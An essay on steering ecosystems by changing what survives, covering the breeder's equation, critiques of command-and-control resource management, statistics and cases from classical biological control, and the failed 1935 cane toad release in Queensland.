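# Steering ecosystems by changing what survives: the record in resource management and what it implies for AI

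## What it means to steer by selection

People who manage pests, fisheries, rivers and wildlife have two broad ways of doing it. A farmer with aphids on a wheat crop, for example, can spray an insecticide or sow strips of flowers along the field edge. The flowers give food and shelter to ladybirds, hoverflies and small parasitic wasps, which then move into the wheat and attack the aphids. Spraying is direct intervention, which means acting on the target itself by killing, removing, capping or forbidding it. Sowing the flowers is indirect steering, which means changing the conditions that determine which organisms or systems survive, reproduce or spread, without deciding each case.

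Governments and landowners have steered ecosystems indirectly for well over a century, using imported predators, viruses and the timing of water releases from dams. The results range from lasting success to lasting damage. The same method is now an option for AI systems, which people copy, modify and abandon in large numbers. To judge the method by this record, it helps to separate two effects that people usually both call "selection".

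### Numbers and traits

An ecological pressure is anything that raises or lowers survival or reproduction, such as a predator, a disease or a lack of water. It changes the size of a population at once. When ladybirds eat half the aphids in a field, the number of aphids falls immediately, whether or not the aphids differ in their inherited traits. Selection is a change over generations in the mix of inherited traits, which happens because carriers of some traits leave more descendants than others.

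LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, a textbook chapter, lists three requirements for selection to change a population: individuals must vary in some trait, their survival and reproduction must depend on that variation, and their offspring must inherit it. *The Role of Theory in Biology* reproduces a version by Endler, which states that if these conditions hold, the population's characteristics will change over generations. The conditions don't include intent, so a manager who meets them by accident will still change the population.

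Removing animals can change a population's size, its inherited traits, or both. Suppose a disease kills 60% of the fish in a lake, regardless of length. The count drops sharply, but the inherited tendency to grow long or short doesn't change. Now suppose anglers take mostly long fish, and the shorter ones breed well enough to replace the losses every year. The count holds steady while the inherited traits shift, so a manager who only counts fish will miss the change.

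Population sizes usually change faster than traits. *How fast is fast?* (DeLong, Forbes and colleagues, 2016) gathered 21 cases from 15 published studies that measured a population's size and one of its traits over the same period, in organisms from algae to humans. Measured as proportional change per generation, the traits changed on average about a quarter as fast as the population sizes, and the trait changed more slowly in more than 82% of the individual time steps. Some of the traits changed because of growing conditions rather than genes, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the speed of selection. A quarter is still not negligible, and according to *How does genetic architecture affect eco-evolutionary dynamics?*, inherited change within a few generations is common and can be quick enough to feed back on population size while a manager is still monitoring it.

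### The breeder's equation

Breeders have a formula for how far a trait will move. It is known as the breeder's equation, and the textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* credits Lush with popularising it in 1937:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average of the trait among the individuals that breed, minus the average in the whole population before selection. The response, R, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on to offspring, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

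The formula follows if the trait values of offspring, plotted against the average of their two parents' values, scatter around a straight line with slope h². Parents who differ from the population average by some amount then have offspring who differ from it, on average, by h² times that amount. Averaging over all the parents that survived to breed gives S for the parents' difference and R for the offspring's.

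In a hypothetical fish population, adults average 50 cm in length. Fishing removes more long fish than short ones, so the surviving breeders average 47 cm, and the selection differential S is −3 cm. If heritability is 0.3, the response R is 0.3 × (−3), or −0.9 cm, and the next generation averages about 49.1 cm. The other 2.1 cm does not carry over, because it came from food, temperature and luck. The calculation assumes equal selection on both sexes. If fishing selected only among females, the drop would be half as large.

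Ten generations of the same fishing would shorten the fish by about 9 cm if heritability and the selection differential both stayed constant, but they seldom do for long. Selection changes the genetic variation it depends on, and *Short-term Changes in the Mean* treats the response to one generation of selection as reasonably predictable and the response to many generations as much less predictable.

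The equation also implies that stopping fishing does not reverse the change in length, because S goes to zero and so does R. The number of fish may recover within a few seasons, but the average length stays near 49.1 cm until something favours long fish again.

The formula works well when people choose the parents directly. LibreTexts describes a long-running Illinois experiment on corn in which the kernels averaged 4.78% oil in 1897. The breeders selected 24 individuals that averaged 5.2%, and the offspring averaged 5.1%. The selected parents were therefore 0.42 percentage points above the original average (S) and their offspring were 0.32 points above it (R), so the offspring kept about three quarters of the parents' advantage. Repeated selection raised the line's oil content from 4.7% in 1896 to 22.1% in 2004.

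The equation can fail in wild populations. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, analysed records of 3,808 nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, a small Australian songbird, from 26 breeding seasons. About 40% of the young died in the four weeks after leaving the nest, and heavier nestlings were more likely to survive. Nestling weight is partly heritable, so a naive use of the equation predicts that the birds would get heavier, but they have not. Hajduk and colleagues found no evidence that the genes for higher weight were also genes for better survival. Weight and survival rose and fell together within and between years, which suggests that good conditions increased both.

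That is one way for the forecast to fail, and *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait* lists others. A genetic link to an unmeasured trait can hold back the trait under selection. Changing conditions can alter the heritability, or the strength of selection, from year to year. Poor conditions can also hide a genetic change. However, *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* reports a reasonable match between predicted and estimated evolution in the date of giving birth in a wild red deer population, though coincidence may explain part of it. The formula can also fail under experimental control. In *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics*, a line under consistent selection for small size did not respond.

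Hajduk and colleagues write that the equation "separates the ecology from the genetics". A manager who changes a pressure has some influence over S, the strength of selection, but whether R, the evolutionary response, follows depends on facts about inheritance that the manager rarely knows in advance.

### Where the two approaches mix

The same measure can act directly on one target and indirectly on another. A law that requires farmers growing insect-killing crops to keep some land free of the toxin regulates the farmers directly. It affects the insect population indirectly, because insects susceptible to the toxin survive on that land and breed. Similarly, a minimum legal size for fish directly restricts which fish a boat may keep, but it also favors fish that mature at a smaller size, whether or not legislators intended it.

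Insecticide likewise both kills insects and leaves behind those with an inherited ability to survive it, which biologists call resistance. Direct intervention is therefore an ecological pressure too, and often a selective one. The remaining difference is that a manager who sprays relies on the killing itself, while one who plants flower strips relies on a chain of events among organisms that nobody directs.

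### The argument against command and control

The main theoretical case for indirectness comes from the ecologists Holling and Meffe (1996). In *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, they described a habit of perceiving a problem, developing a solution and applying it, expecting it to work directly and almost everywhere. They did not object to the habit itself, since hygiene, medicine and food storage depend on it. But it assumes that the problem is simple and clearly bounded and that effects are proportional to causes, which they argued is rarely true of ecosystems. Managers who hold an ecosystem steady reduce its natural range of variation and therefore its resilience, so it collapses under shocks it once absorbed.

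*Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) defines engineering resilience as the speed at which a system returns to its resting state, and ecological resilience as the size of the disturbance it can absorb before it turns into a different kind of system. Holling was concerned with ecological resilience. A system can recover quickly from small shocks even when a slightly larger one would transform it.

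His best-explained example is grazing in the dry grasslands of eastern and southern Africa. Wild herds used to graze them in intense bursts with pauses between. Deep-rooted, drought-tolerant grasses had the advantage during the bursts, and leafier, more productive grasses had it during the pauses, so both persisted. Ranchers instead kept cattle at a constant, moderate density, and so unintentionally changed which grasses survived. Under steady grazing the leafy grasses always had the advantage, and the land became more productive for a while. When drought came, too few of the tolerant grasses remained to hold soil and water, and woody shrubs could take over.

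Two other cases followed the same pattern. In eastern Canada during the 1950s and 1960s, spraying against the spruce budworm, an insect that strips conifers of their needles, kept trees alive and pulp mills supplied, and the mills expanded. But moderate infestation and half-protected foliage spread over larger and larger areas, leaving the forest vulnerable to a worse outbreak than any before. On the west coast of North America, salmon hatcheries made catches larger and more predictable, which attracted more boats. The extra fishing drove many of the less productive wild stocks to local extinction, and the industry came to depend on a few hatchery-supported stocks whose productivity then began to fall.

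Holling and Meffe also made an argument about institutions, which may be more original. Early success leads an agency to concentrate on efficient control and to cut research and monitoring. Industry invests on the assumption that control will continue, then lobbies for more of it. The agency is left with fewer ways to notice trouble and less freedom to respond. As a remedy, they preferred incentives to further regulation and proposed a "Golden Rule" that managers should retain the critical types and ranges of natural variation. The European Environment Agency drew a related conclusion from its own case studies, finding that managers' continued dependence on traditional approaches had contributed to the catastrophic decline of some resources.

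The mechanism is plausible, and in the grassland case it is spelled out step by step. But the examples are all systems that went wrong, so they cannot show how often tight control goes wrong. Holling looked for a counterexample and found one in warm-blooded animals. The range of internal temperature that an animal can survive is about 40 degrees centigrade wide in cold-blooded land animals, 30 in cold-blooded aquatic animals and only 20 in birds and mammals, which regulate their temperature tightly. This control reduces their resilience, as Holling's theory implies, but they still flourish. Holling also came to think that the decline of a managed system need not be permanent, since a crisis can prompt an agency to learn something new.

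*The pathology of command and control* (Cox 2016), which combines the theory with related work by James Scott and James Acheson, makes the argument harder to cite in favour of indirect steering. Cox uses "command and control" to mean an excess of centralised authority, whatever instrument the authority uses. By that definition, a ministry that releases one foreign predator across a whole continent is both steering indirectly and practising command and control. Cox also argues that the failures of strong control do not show that weak control is better. Without any control, users of a shared resource may exhaust it, and local communities are as capable as ministries of treating symptoms rather than causes. The sensible questions are how much control to exert and what type.

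### Pressures that nobody can recall

One danger of indirect steering is that it can be hard to reverse. A farmer who regrets an insecticide can stop buying it, but a predator that has established itself keeps breeding without further help. This makes the predator cheap to maintain, but it also means that it may go on eating species that its importers never considered.

The danger varies greatly between levers. A dam operator can close the gates the next morning, but nobody can recall a released virus. Even if the pressure stops, the old state may not return. Holling warned that some ecosystems, once they have flipped, return only through deliberate intervention, "and even then success is not assured". Direct intervention does not reliably avoid this problem, as the lost salmon stocks show. Still, a mistake that reproduces is worse than one that continues only if it is funded each year, and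 it seems reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before a release than before a trial that the manager can end.

### How to judge a case

A fair account of any case states which pressure people changed, what they expected, what happened and how the direct alternative fared. The expectation matters because people can easily revise the goal afterwards. An imported wasp that establishes itself and spreads but leaves the pest as common as before has failed as pest control, even though the introduction succeeded. The account should also include non-target harm, meaning damage to species or people the measure was not aimed at, even when the pest declines. It should say when the result was judged, because budworm spraying looked like a success for years.

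Comparing a method with the direct alternative can reverse the judgement of how well it worked. If a natural enemy cuts a pest population by 40%, that is a poor result when spraying reliably cuts it by 90% at a similar cost, but a very good one when the pest has become resistant and spraying cuts it by only 10%. Spraying also has to be repeated every season, so the comparison should cover several years. Sometimes the pest would have declined anyway, in which case the decline can't be attributed to either method.

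The hardest requirement is to count the forgotten failures. Suppose that of ten releases of natural enemies, two control their pest, one becomes a notorious disaster, and seven die out or make no visible difference. If textbooks cover only the two successes and newspapers only the disaster, someone who reads both would put the chance of success at two in three and the chance of disaster at one in three, when the true rates were two in ten and one in ten. Only a full list of attempts corrects both errors. Without one, a few famous cases can show that an outcome is possible but not how likely it is.

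## Importing natural enemies to control pests

Attempts to control pests with imported natural enemies, including the failures, have been recorded more completely than most other kinds of indirect steering. Many of the worst insect pests and weeds are foreign species that arrived without the predators, parasites and diseases that attacked them at home. In classical biological control, managers collect one of these enemies from the pest's home region and release it where the pest has invaded, aiming for it to establish and suppress the pest permanently. They are trying to reduce the pest's numbers, not change its inherited traits.

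### Why one release can be enough

*Classical biological control of insect pests of trees* (Kenis, Hurley and colleagues, 2017) sets out the steps of a programme. Researchers identify the pest and its region of origin, search there for its enemies, and assess what share of the pest's deaths each enemy causes. They ship the promising ones to a quarantine laboratory, breed them and test what else they attack. This testing is now often the slowest step. If regulators approve, staff release the enemy at chosen sites and then monitor whether it persists, whether the pest declines and whether other species are harmed.

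The aim is a low density, not eradication. Kenis and colleagues know of no continent where an imported enemy has eradicated its target insect. A simple textbook model of an enemy that eats only one pest shows why. Let N be the number of pests per square metre and P the number of enemies:

dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = baNP − mP

Here r is the pest's growth rate without enemies, a is the area one enemy searches per day, b is the number of new enemies that each killed pest yields, and m is the enemy's daily death rate. The enemy population holds steady when its births equal its deaths, which happens at a pest density of

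N* = m/(ab)

Suppose a wasp searches two square metres a day, raises one offspring on each pest it finds, and has a 10% chance of dying each day. Then N*, the equilibrium pest density, is 0.1/2, or one pest per 20 square metres. The wasps multiply above that density and dwindle below it. N* does not depend on the pest's growth rate, r, so a faster-breeding pest supports more wasps but has the same equilibrium density.

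The model is too simple, since it leaves out weather and the crop, and its populations cycle around N* forever instead of settling there. But it explains how two similar enemies can give very different results. In the early 1970s the cassava mealybug, a sap-sucking insect from South America, reached Africa on plant cuttings. The mealybug and a mite that arrived the same way caused severe food insecurity for more than 200 million people. Researchers released two closely related parasitoids, wasps whose larvae develop in the mealybug and kill it. One, *Anagyrus lopezi*, spread across the continent and kept mealybug numbers low, while the other apparently failed beyond its first release sites in Benin. *Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses* (Gutierrez, Ponti and colleagues, 2025) simulated the crop, the pest and both wasps under African weather. On its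 own, the second wasp became abundant but left too many mealybugs to protect the crop. With both wasps present, yields returned to about 95% of their pre-invasion level, mainly because of *A. lopezi*.

An enemy that eats many kinds of prey does not starve when the pest becomes rare, so it can keep hunting the pest below N*. Early practitioners considered this an advantage, but abundant prey can also keep the enemy numerous while it drives a rare native species extinct.

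### The ladybird and the cactus moth

In the 1880s cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect from Australia, was ruining orange groves in California, and growers washed and fumigated their trees with little lasting effect. In the winter of 1888–89 Albert Koebele, an entomologist working for the US Department of Agriculture, shipped 129 vedalia beetles, small ladybirds that eat little besides the scale, from Australia to Los Angeles. Within about a year their descendants, helped by a parasitic Australian fly, had reduced the scale to a minor problem. Egypt imported the beetle in 1890, and *Classical biological control against insect pests* (Seehausen, Afonso and colleagues, 2021) records complete control there too.

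The second founding success was against prickly pear, a group of American cacti that had overrun some 24 million hectares of eastern Australia by the mid-1920s. Poisoning or clearing it often cost more than the land was worth. In 1925 entomologists brought about 2,750 eggs of the moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* from Argentina, and releases began the next year. The caterpillars tunnel through the cactus pads, and by 1933 they had destroyed most of the dense stands.

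Australia has no native cacti, so the moth had no native relatives of its target to attack there, but the Americas have many. In 1957 the moth was released on Caribbean islands to control prickly pears that were native there. Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019) report in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* that it then reached Florida from the Dominican Republic, either unaided or on nursery plants, and now threatens native prickly pears there, including a critically endangered species. They conclude that the moth should not have been released in the Caribbean, because its spread to the United States was foreseeable and because using foreign insects against native plants is unwise.

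The moth's host specificity, or how narrowly it keeps to its intended target, was the same in Florida as in Queensland, but the plants within its reach were different. An approval based on one country's plants is therefore little evidence that the moth is safe in the next country, and the moth can spread across the border.

### What the full list shows

BIOCAT, a database maintained by the agricultural research organisation CABI, lists deliberate introductions of insects to control insect pests since the late nineteenth century. It records 6,158 introductions through the end of 2010, of 2,384 enemy species against 588 pest species in 148 countries. The introduced insects became established in 2,007 cases (32.6%) and gave satisfactory control in 620 (10.1%). The successful introductions controlled 172 of the pest species (29.3%).

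An introduction is one enemy species brought into one country, dated by the first year this happened. Control is satisfactory if people need other measures only occasionally, only in small areas, or not at all. Partial control does not qualify. The 10.1% is the share of introductions that led to satisfactory control. The 29.3% is the share of pests that came under satisfactory control in at least one place, even if they are rampant everywhere else. When two introduced enemies together control one pest, both are counted among the 620.

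Missing reports lower the rates and other reporting habits raise them, but nobody has measured which bias is larger. In the breakdown by decade, the compilers count an introduction with no known result as a failure to establish, and an established enemy with no known effect as one that gave no control. Researchers probably publish successes more readily than failures, and they may report a spectacular early decline in a pest before it rebounds. The compilers knew of several overstated results from their own fieldwork.

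Even careful users can misread such a list. The first published summary, in 1992, gave the number of pest species controlled as 421. Apparently no one questioned this figure until the compilers updated the database more than twenty years later. They concluded that it was a count of programmes, so a pest controlled in two countries had been counted twice. The correct number of species was less than half as large.

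Success rates were high early in the twentieth century, partly because many countries reused the same few proven enemies, and they declined towards the middle of the century. In the 1950s and 1960s practitioners released large numbers of species, often after little study, and brought comparatively few new pests under control. Rates of both establishment and control then rose each decade through the 1990s, when more than half of introductions established. The most likely reason is that practitioners did more research before release. The figures for the 2000s look worse, but many outcomes from that decade were still unpublished in 2010.

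Success also varied widely between pests. Kenis and colleagues report that, on woody plants, enemies did best against scale insects, aphids and their relatives, while only about 2% of introductions against moths led to control. One North American programme released more than 700,000 predators of about 33 species against the balsam woolly adelgid, an insect that attacks fir trees, without achieving significant control. Kenis and colleagues suggest that some invaders do well because the local trees lack resistance to them, in which case the absence of natural enemies is not the main problem. Seehausen and colleagues found that, in Europe, North Africa and the Middle East, few traits of the enemy predicted success, but repeated introductions of the same enemy against the same pest made it more likely.

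Some pests would have declined without imported enemies. The ambermarked birch leafminer, a European insect, became a severe pest in central Canada in the 1970s. Its numbers crashed in the 1990s, when a parasitoid that had probably switched from a North American host began attacking it. Such declines are unpredictable. In Europe, dozens of local parasitoid species attack the invasive horse-chestnut leafminer with no visible effect on the damage it does.

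BIOCAT has had no full update since 2010. Van Lenteren and Bueno (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents*, still used a 2010 version and warned that it cannot be relied on for the last decade or two. Their results for Latin America show how much the success rate depends on how success is defined. In BIOCAT, 45% of the foreign species that established in the region significantly reduced a pest. In a book of national histories that they also analysed, the success rate for established foreign parasitoids was 88%. The book is more recent and covers more kinds of biological control, but many of its chapters also lack quantitative data to support their judgments of success.

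### Weeds

Enemies of weeds establish about twice as often. *Biological control of weeds* (Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues, 2018) analysed a world catalogue of 1,555 releases made against 175 weed species up to the end of 2012, and found that 63.2% established. Among the 940 established releases old enough to judge, 23.9% had a heavy impact, meaning that land managers needed other methods far less or not at all. That is about 14% of all releases, the fairer figure to compare with BIOCAT's 10.1%.

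Schwarzländer and colleagues also report that 65.7% of targeted weeds came under some control. This figure is not comparable with BIOCAT's 29.3%, because they count the same weed separately in each country or region and treat a moderate impact, or a heavy impact in only some places, as control.

The online edition, iBiocontrol's *Biological Control of Weeds*, now lists releases to the end of 2020. *Traits of insect herbivores and target weeds* (Panta, Schwarzländer and colleagues, 2024) analysed the insects and mites released up to 2012, using outcomes updated to December 2021. Of 881 rated releases, 22.6% had a heavy impact and 42.3% had slight impact or none. Several more years of observation had barely changed the results. Heavy impacts were most common against weeds of rivers and lakes and against plants that spread without seed.

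### Damage to other species

Hinz and colleagues searched the records of weed biocontrol for every released agent that had attacked a native or useful plant in the field. They found that 60 of 457 agents (13.1%) had done so, in 122 of 1,517 releases (8.0%). Most of the damage was limited. In 14% of the separate cases, hungry insects that had stripped the weed chewed on unrelated plants for a few days or weeks. In 44%, insects also attacked relatives of the weed growing nearby, but the attacks did not persist where the weed was absent. The serious cases were the 33% in which the insect could live on the other plant indefinitely.

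Only two of the 457 agents, both seed-eating weevils used against thistles in North America, looked capable of shrinking a native plant's whole population. Population models predict that the weevils will hasten the extinction of Pitcher's thistle, which the United States and Canada list as threatened. The cactus moth in Florida is another case.

There is less evidence about insects released to control other insects. Of 313 parasitoids introduced into North America, researchers have found 16% on hosts other than their targets. In Hawaii, they have found the same for 22% of 243 agents. An occasional attack does not necessarily reduce a species' population, and by 2009 researchers had measured harm to native biodiversity from only eight such agents worldwide. But they had often not looked for harm, and for 50 of 87 insects released in the continental United States, the literature contained no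 information about effects on other species. Van Lenteren and Bueno note that, until about 50 years ago, people did not usually monitor releases for harm.

*Compsilura concinnata*, a parasitic fly from Europe, is one of the eight. American entomologists began releasing it in 1906 to control the gypsy moth, which was stripping trees in New England. The fly has several generations a year and the gypsy moth only one, so the fly also needs other hosts. It has more than 200 known hosts and has reduced some populations of native North American moths, including giant silk moths. It also brought a second invasive pest, the brown-tail moth, under control, so any judgment of the fly depends on how one weighs the pest control against the harm to native moths.

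Officials took the predatory rosy wolfsnail, *Euglandina rosea*, from Florida to Hawaii in 1955, and later to other Pacific islands, to eat the giant African snail, a crop pest. It ate native snails instead. It arrived on Moorea, in French Polynesia, in 1977, and within about ten years the island's native *Partula* tree snails were extinct in the wild. There is no good evidence that it controlled the giant African snail.

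BIOCAT and the weed catalogue leave out predators of this kind, as well as the cane toad and the mongooses that planters brought to Jamaica in 1872 to kill rats. The mongooses went on to eat ground-nesting birds and reptiles. The best statistics on harm therefore cover the safer part of the practice.

A natural enemy with a narrow diet can still pose risks. The flies that form galls in the seed heads of spotted knapweed, a European weed in North America, rarely attack other plants. But for decades they were abundant and did little to reduce the weed, and deer mice fed on their larvae and multiplied. An enemy that suppresses its host also limits its own numbers, so a specialist that works well is safer than one that doesn't.

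### Testing before release

Before releasing a natural enemy, researchers test its host specificity to predict what it will eat. For an insect meant to control a weed, they list the weed's closest relatives, then more distant ones, and add crops and rare native species. In quarantine they offer the insect these plants, sometimes beside the weed and sometimes alone, and record whether it feeds, lays eggs and completes its life cycle.

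Caged insects will accept plants that they ignore outdoors. Landcare Research's *The Biological Control of Weeds Book* gives the example of the gorse spider mite, which laid eggs on dwarf beans during testing but never colonises them in the field. Field observations can correct such errors. Researchers in South Africa considered using a leaf beetle, *Leptinotarsa texana*, against an invasive nightshade. In the laboratory the beetle developed on eggplant and several native plants, but nobody had recorded it as a pest of eggplant in its home range. They released it, and it now damages the weed heavily. Hinz and colleagues know of one non-target attack, on a private eggplant patch.

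The species on which researchers test natural enemies have changed with what people wanted to protect. Before 1960, researchers tested agents for weed control on crops or not at all. From 1961 to 1990, they added relatives of the weed, but usually species from the weed's homeland. They began regularly including plants native to the country of release only around 1990. Such testing began later for insects released against other insects, and it is harder because relatedness to the target pest predicts a parasitoid's hosts less well.

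Over these periods the share of weed releases that led to attacks on other plants fell from 14.8% to 5.3%, and the share of agents able to live indefinitely on a non-target plant fell from 12% to 1%. Time may explain part of the decline, because an insect released in 2005 has had far fewer years to find new hosts and be noticed on them than one released in 1905. But the errors also support testing, because 58 of the 62 cases that nobody had predicted involved plants that nobody had tested. In the other four, a test had wrongly cleared the plant, and none of these led to significant harm.

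Testing is of little use if people discount the results. About half of the cases on record were predictable from information available before release. European surveys had shown that the thistle weevils fed on several genera of thistles, but agencies released them anyway. Researchers tested the first of these weevils, *Rhinocyllus conicus*, on only one native American thistle, and only for adult feeding, and the rules in the 1960s did not require more.

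### Whether regulators are now too cautious

Until the 1980s most people in the field regarded classical biological control as very safe. Kenis and colleagues date the change to papers by Howarth in 1983 and 1991, which drew attention to damage in Hawaii. In a student debate published in *Transforming entomology to adapt to global concerns*, Oladipupo, Carroll and colleagues (2023) argue the critics' side. They say that a natural enemy's effect on native species is hard to predict, that nobody can withdraw the enemy once it has established, and that it may spread to places no one assessed. The last two problems both occurred with the cactus moth.

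Defenders of the method, such as Gutierrez and colleagues, cite a count of 226 insect pests and 57 weeds under partial or complete control, against ten cases with harmful outcomes. They also note that introductions slowed after 1990 as attention moved from benefits to risks. Ten cases among thousands of releases is well under 1%, but that percentage makes the method look safer than it is, because most of the insects released against other insects never established and so could do neither lasting good nor lasting harm. Measured against successes, the count implies one harmful case for every 28 pests controlled. The ten cases also exclude the cactus moth in Florida, which harms native cacti, because nobody released it there deliberately.

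*Successes We May Not Have Had*, by Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, provides better evidence of excessive caution. They studied five insects used successfully against weeds in the United States and compared the tests made before release with what the insects later did. In general, the tests had either predicted the risk to other plants accurately or overestimated it. Yet after comparing the five with insects that regulators had recently refused, they concluded that none of the five would be likely to win approval today. Strict rules can therefore block useful agents, but the study doesn't measure how many harmful agents those rules have kept out, because it chose the five for their success.

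The slowdown has other causes besides fear. Kenis and colleagues note that introductions began to fall before the criticism started, probably because pesticide use grew after the Second World War. More recently, international rules on who may export a country's organisms have delayed or stopped some programmes. *Insect biological control* (2025), a global review, lists frequent failure, slow results and non-target harm as problems with importing natural enemies.

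Refusing to release a natural enemy can also cause harm. In the 1990s a South American scale insect was driving the gumwood, a tree found only on the island of St Helena, towards extinction, until an imported ladybird saved the tree. Under New Zealand law, regulators weigh a release's expected benefits against its expected harm. In the years after 1998 they approved agents against 11 weeds and four insect pests, and reviewers two decades later found no sign of environmental damage. That is a short period for this field, but the record suggests that regulators can require careful testing and still approve agents steadily. The case for accepting some risk is strongest where the pest is devastating and the proposed enemy has already worked elsewhere.

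### Costs compared with pesticides

Kenis and colleagues collected estimated benefit-cost ratios for controlling pests with imported natural enemies. The ratios range from 199 to 738 over 40 years for the cassava mealybug in Africa. They are lower for the European spruce sawfly, at 19 over 14 years, and the winter moth in Canada, at 15 over 30 years. The average ratio for chemical control is 2.5, according to a 1990 Australian estimate.

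Economists tend to evaluate the programmes that worked, so these ratios should be lowered to account for failures. Suppose every programme costs the same, three in ten control their pest and return 15 times their cost, and the other seven achieve nothing. The average return is then 4.5 times the cost, which still beats spraying, but by much less than the famous cases imply. The ratios also leave out damage to wild species from both imported enemies and pesticides. Herbicides and insecticides harm native plants, soil life and people, but usually near where they are applied.

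Pesticides work faster than imported enemies. A grower with an outbreak this month cannot wait years for researchers to find a wasp, test it in quarantine and let its numbers build up. But repeated spraying is often too expensive on remote rangeland or in a large forest, and it may be illegal near water, so the realistic alternative to an imported enemy in those places is to do nothing.

The economic advantage depends on the enemy sustaining itself. Australia controls the Sirex woodwasp, a pest of pine plantations, partly with a parasitic nematode that foresters have to reapply regularly. Over 40 years, that programme returned about 2.5 times its cost, the same as the average for chemicals.

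## Cane toads in Australia

The cane toad, *Rhinella marina*, is a large poisonous toad whose native range runs from southern Texas through Central and South America. Government entomologists in Queensland released it in 1935 to eat the beetles damaging the state's sugar cane. The toad did not control the beetles, and it has since killed native predators across much of northern Australia. The release was not classical biological control in the strict sense, because the beetles were native to Queensland and so had left no enemies behind in another country, and because the toad eats almost any small animal it can catch.

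### The decision to import the toads

White grubs, the larvae of several native beetles, eat the roots of sugar cane. *Entomology in the service of the State* (Griggs 2005) describes their outbreaks between 1880 and 1950 as a major agricultural crisis that caused heavy losses for growers and millers. Cane farmers lobbied for help, and from 1900 the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations employed entomologists to work on the problem. The entomologists had small budgets and crude poisons such as arsenic, since modern insecticides did not arrive until the 1940s. They had also recently seen an imported moth clear the prickly pear.

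The evidence for the toad came from Puerto Rico, where sugar growers had introduced it in 1920 and 1924. George Wolcott, an entomologist at the island's experiment station, reported in 1934 that white grubs had gone from a major pest to a comparative rarity in less than ten years. The clearest sign was that growers on the south coast could now cut the cane and let it grow again from the old roots. When grubs were abundant, they destroyed the roots, and growers had to plough and replant after each harvest. In *The Present Status of White Grub Parasites in Puerto Rico*, Wolcott acknowledged that growers had also switched to different cane varieties, but he credited the toad almost entirely for the decline. His account includes no comparison with fields that had the new varieties but no toads.

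In 1931 Raquel Dexter studied what the toads ate by examining the stomachs of 300 of them from 18 places in the cane-growing lowlands. Wolcott, in *What the Giant Surinam Toad, Bufo marinus L., Is Eating Now*, reports that beetles of the family that produces white grubs made up 43.3% of the food by bulk. The species that damaged cane made up just over a quarter. Millipedes accounted for another quarter and weevils for a sixth. The toads also ate a wasp that parasitises some of the grubs. Stomach contents prove that a predator eats a pest, but not that it eats enough to make the pest scarce.

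Dexter's paper reached the rest of the industry in 1932, at an international congress of sugar technologists in Puerto Rico. Cyril Pemberton, an entomologist from Hawaii, was so impressed that he shipped 154 toads home. Arthur Bell, of the Queensland bureau, returned home and recommended them. When Queensland collected its own toads from Hawaii three years later, the toads had not been in Hawaii long enough for anyone to learn much about lasting benefits or harm that develops slowly.

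Queensland Historical Atlas' *Introducing the cane toad* describes how Pemberton and a colleague drove around the lawns of suburban Honolulu with Reginald Mungomery of the Queensland bureau on the night of 1 June 1935 and put 51 male and 51 female toads in a sack. One died on the voyage. The other 101 went into a purpose-built pen near Gordonvale, in far north Queensland, and laid eggs within about a week. On 19 August Mungomery and an assistant released 2,400 toads at sites around the town.

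The Bureau had shown that the toads would breed in captivity, but it had not studied how they might affect other animals. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*, the Bureau had also not determined whether they would eat Queensland's cane beetles. *The Queenslander*, a weekly newspaper, reassured readers that there was no evidence the toad would be harmful. It also argued that because the toad fed at night, it would not eat useful insects that fly by day.

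The introduction of cane toads met the standards of the time. The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* lists the national science body, the sugar industry, the Queensland premier and the prime minister among the toad's supporters. The toads met quarantine rules, and scientists abroad had reviewed the case for them. In *Cane Toads*, a book-length history, Turvey (2013) argues that good intentions and a commitment to solving the industry's problem kept scientists from seeing the risks. Competent people following the normal procedure made the mistake, so more competence alone would probably not have prevented it.

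Beekeepers were uneasy from the start, but only one scientist objected publicly. Walter Froggatt, the retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, warned that the toad "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". It had no enemies, ate anything and bred all year. Other scientists called this biologically impossible and accused him of "an incurable bias". But the federal health department agreed with Froggatt and banned further releases in late 1935. After cane growers protested and the Queensland government lobbied, Prime Minister Joseph Lyons overruled the department in 1936.

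The ban would probably have changed little even if it had lasted, because thousands of young toads were already loose around Gordonvale and Innisfail when the department announced it. Froggatt's objection could have worked only before the first release, and he made it afterward.

### Why the beetles survived

Cane toads hunt on the ground, mostly at night. They can't reach the grubs under the soil, so they had to catch the adult beetles. They could do this in Puerto Rico because the adults there fed in trees at night and returned to the soil each morning, passing the toads twice. But Queensland's greyback beetle, after it first emerges from the ground, spends about two weeks among feeding and resting trees and comes down again only to lay eggs.

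*Toad Army Lands* (Miller, 2012), a survey of press coverage by a librarian at the State Library of Queensland, reproduces a 1935 article from a Rockhampton newspaper that described this difference as the toads arrived. The article concluded that success would depend on how long the beetles spent on the ground, which observers could determine once the toads were numerous. A few weeks of watching the beetles before any release would have answered this. According to EBSCO's *Cane Toads in Australia*, the other main pest, French's beetle, was no easier to catch because it came out when the toads were inactive.

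No one seems to have measured the toad's effect on the crop until recently. Downie (2023) recounts a 2020 analysis by Rick Shine and colleagues that found no significant rise in sugar production after the release. Shine's group also suggested that the toads may have helped the beetles a little by eating the ants and poisoning the lizards that prey on them.

The toad's broad diet made the failure worse, because the toad could thrive in Queensland on other prey without controlling any pests. In Puerto Rico, its numbers did track the beetles to some extent. Wolcott and Martorell, in *The Seasonal Cycle of Insect Abundance in Puerto Rican Cane Fields*, reported that the toads became scarcer as the beetles did, then gathered wherever a local outbreak occurred. Their evidence is mostly toad droppings and field notes, not counts of grubs, but it fits a predator whose habitat overlaps its prey's.

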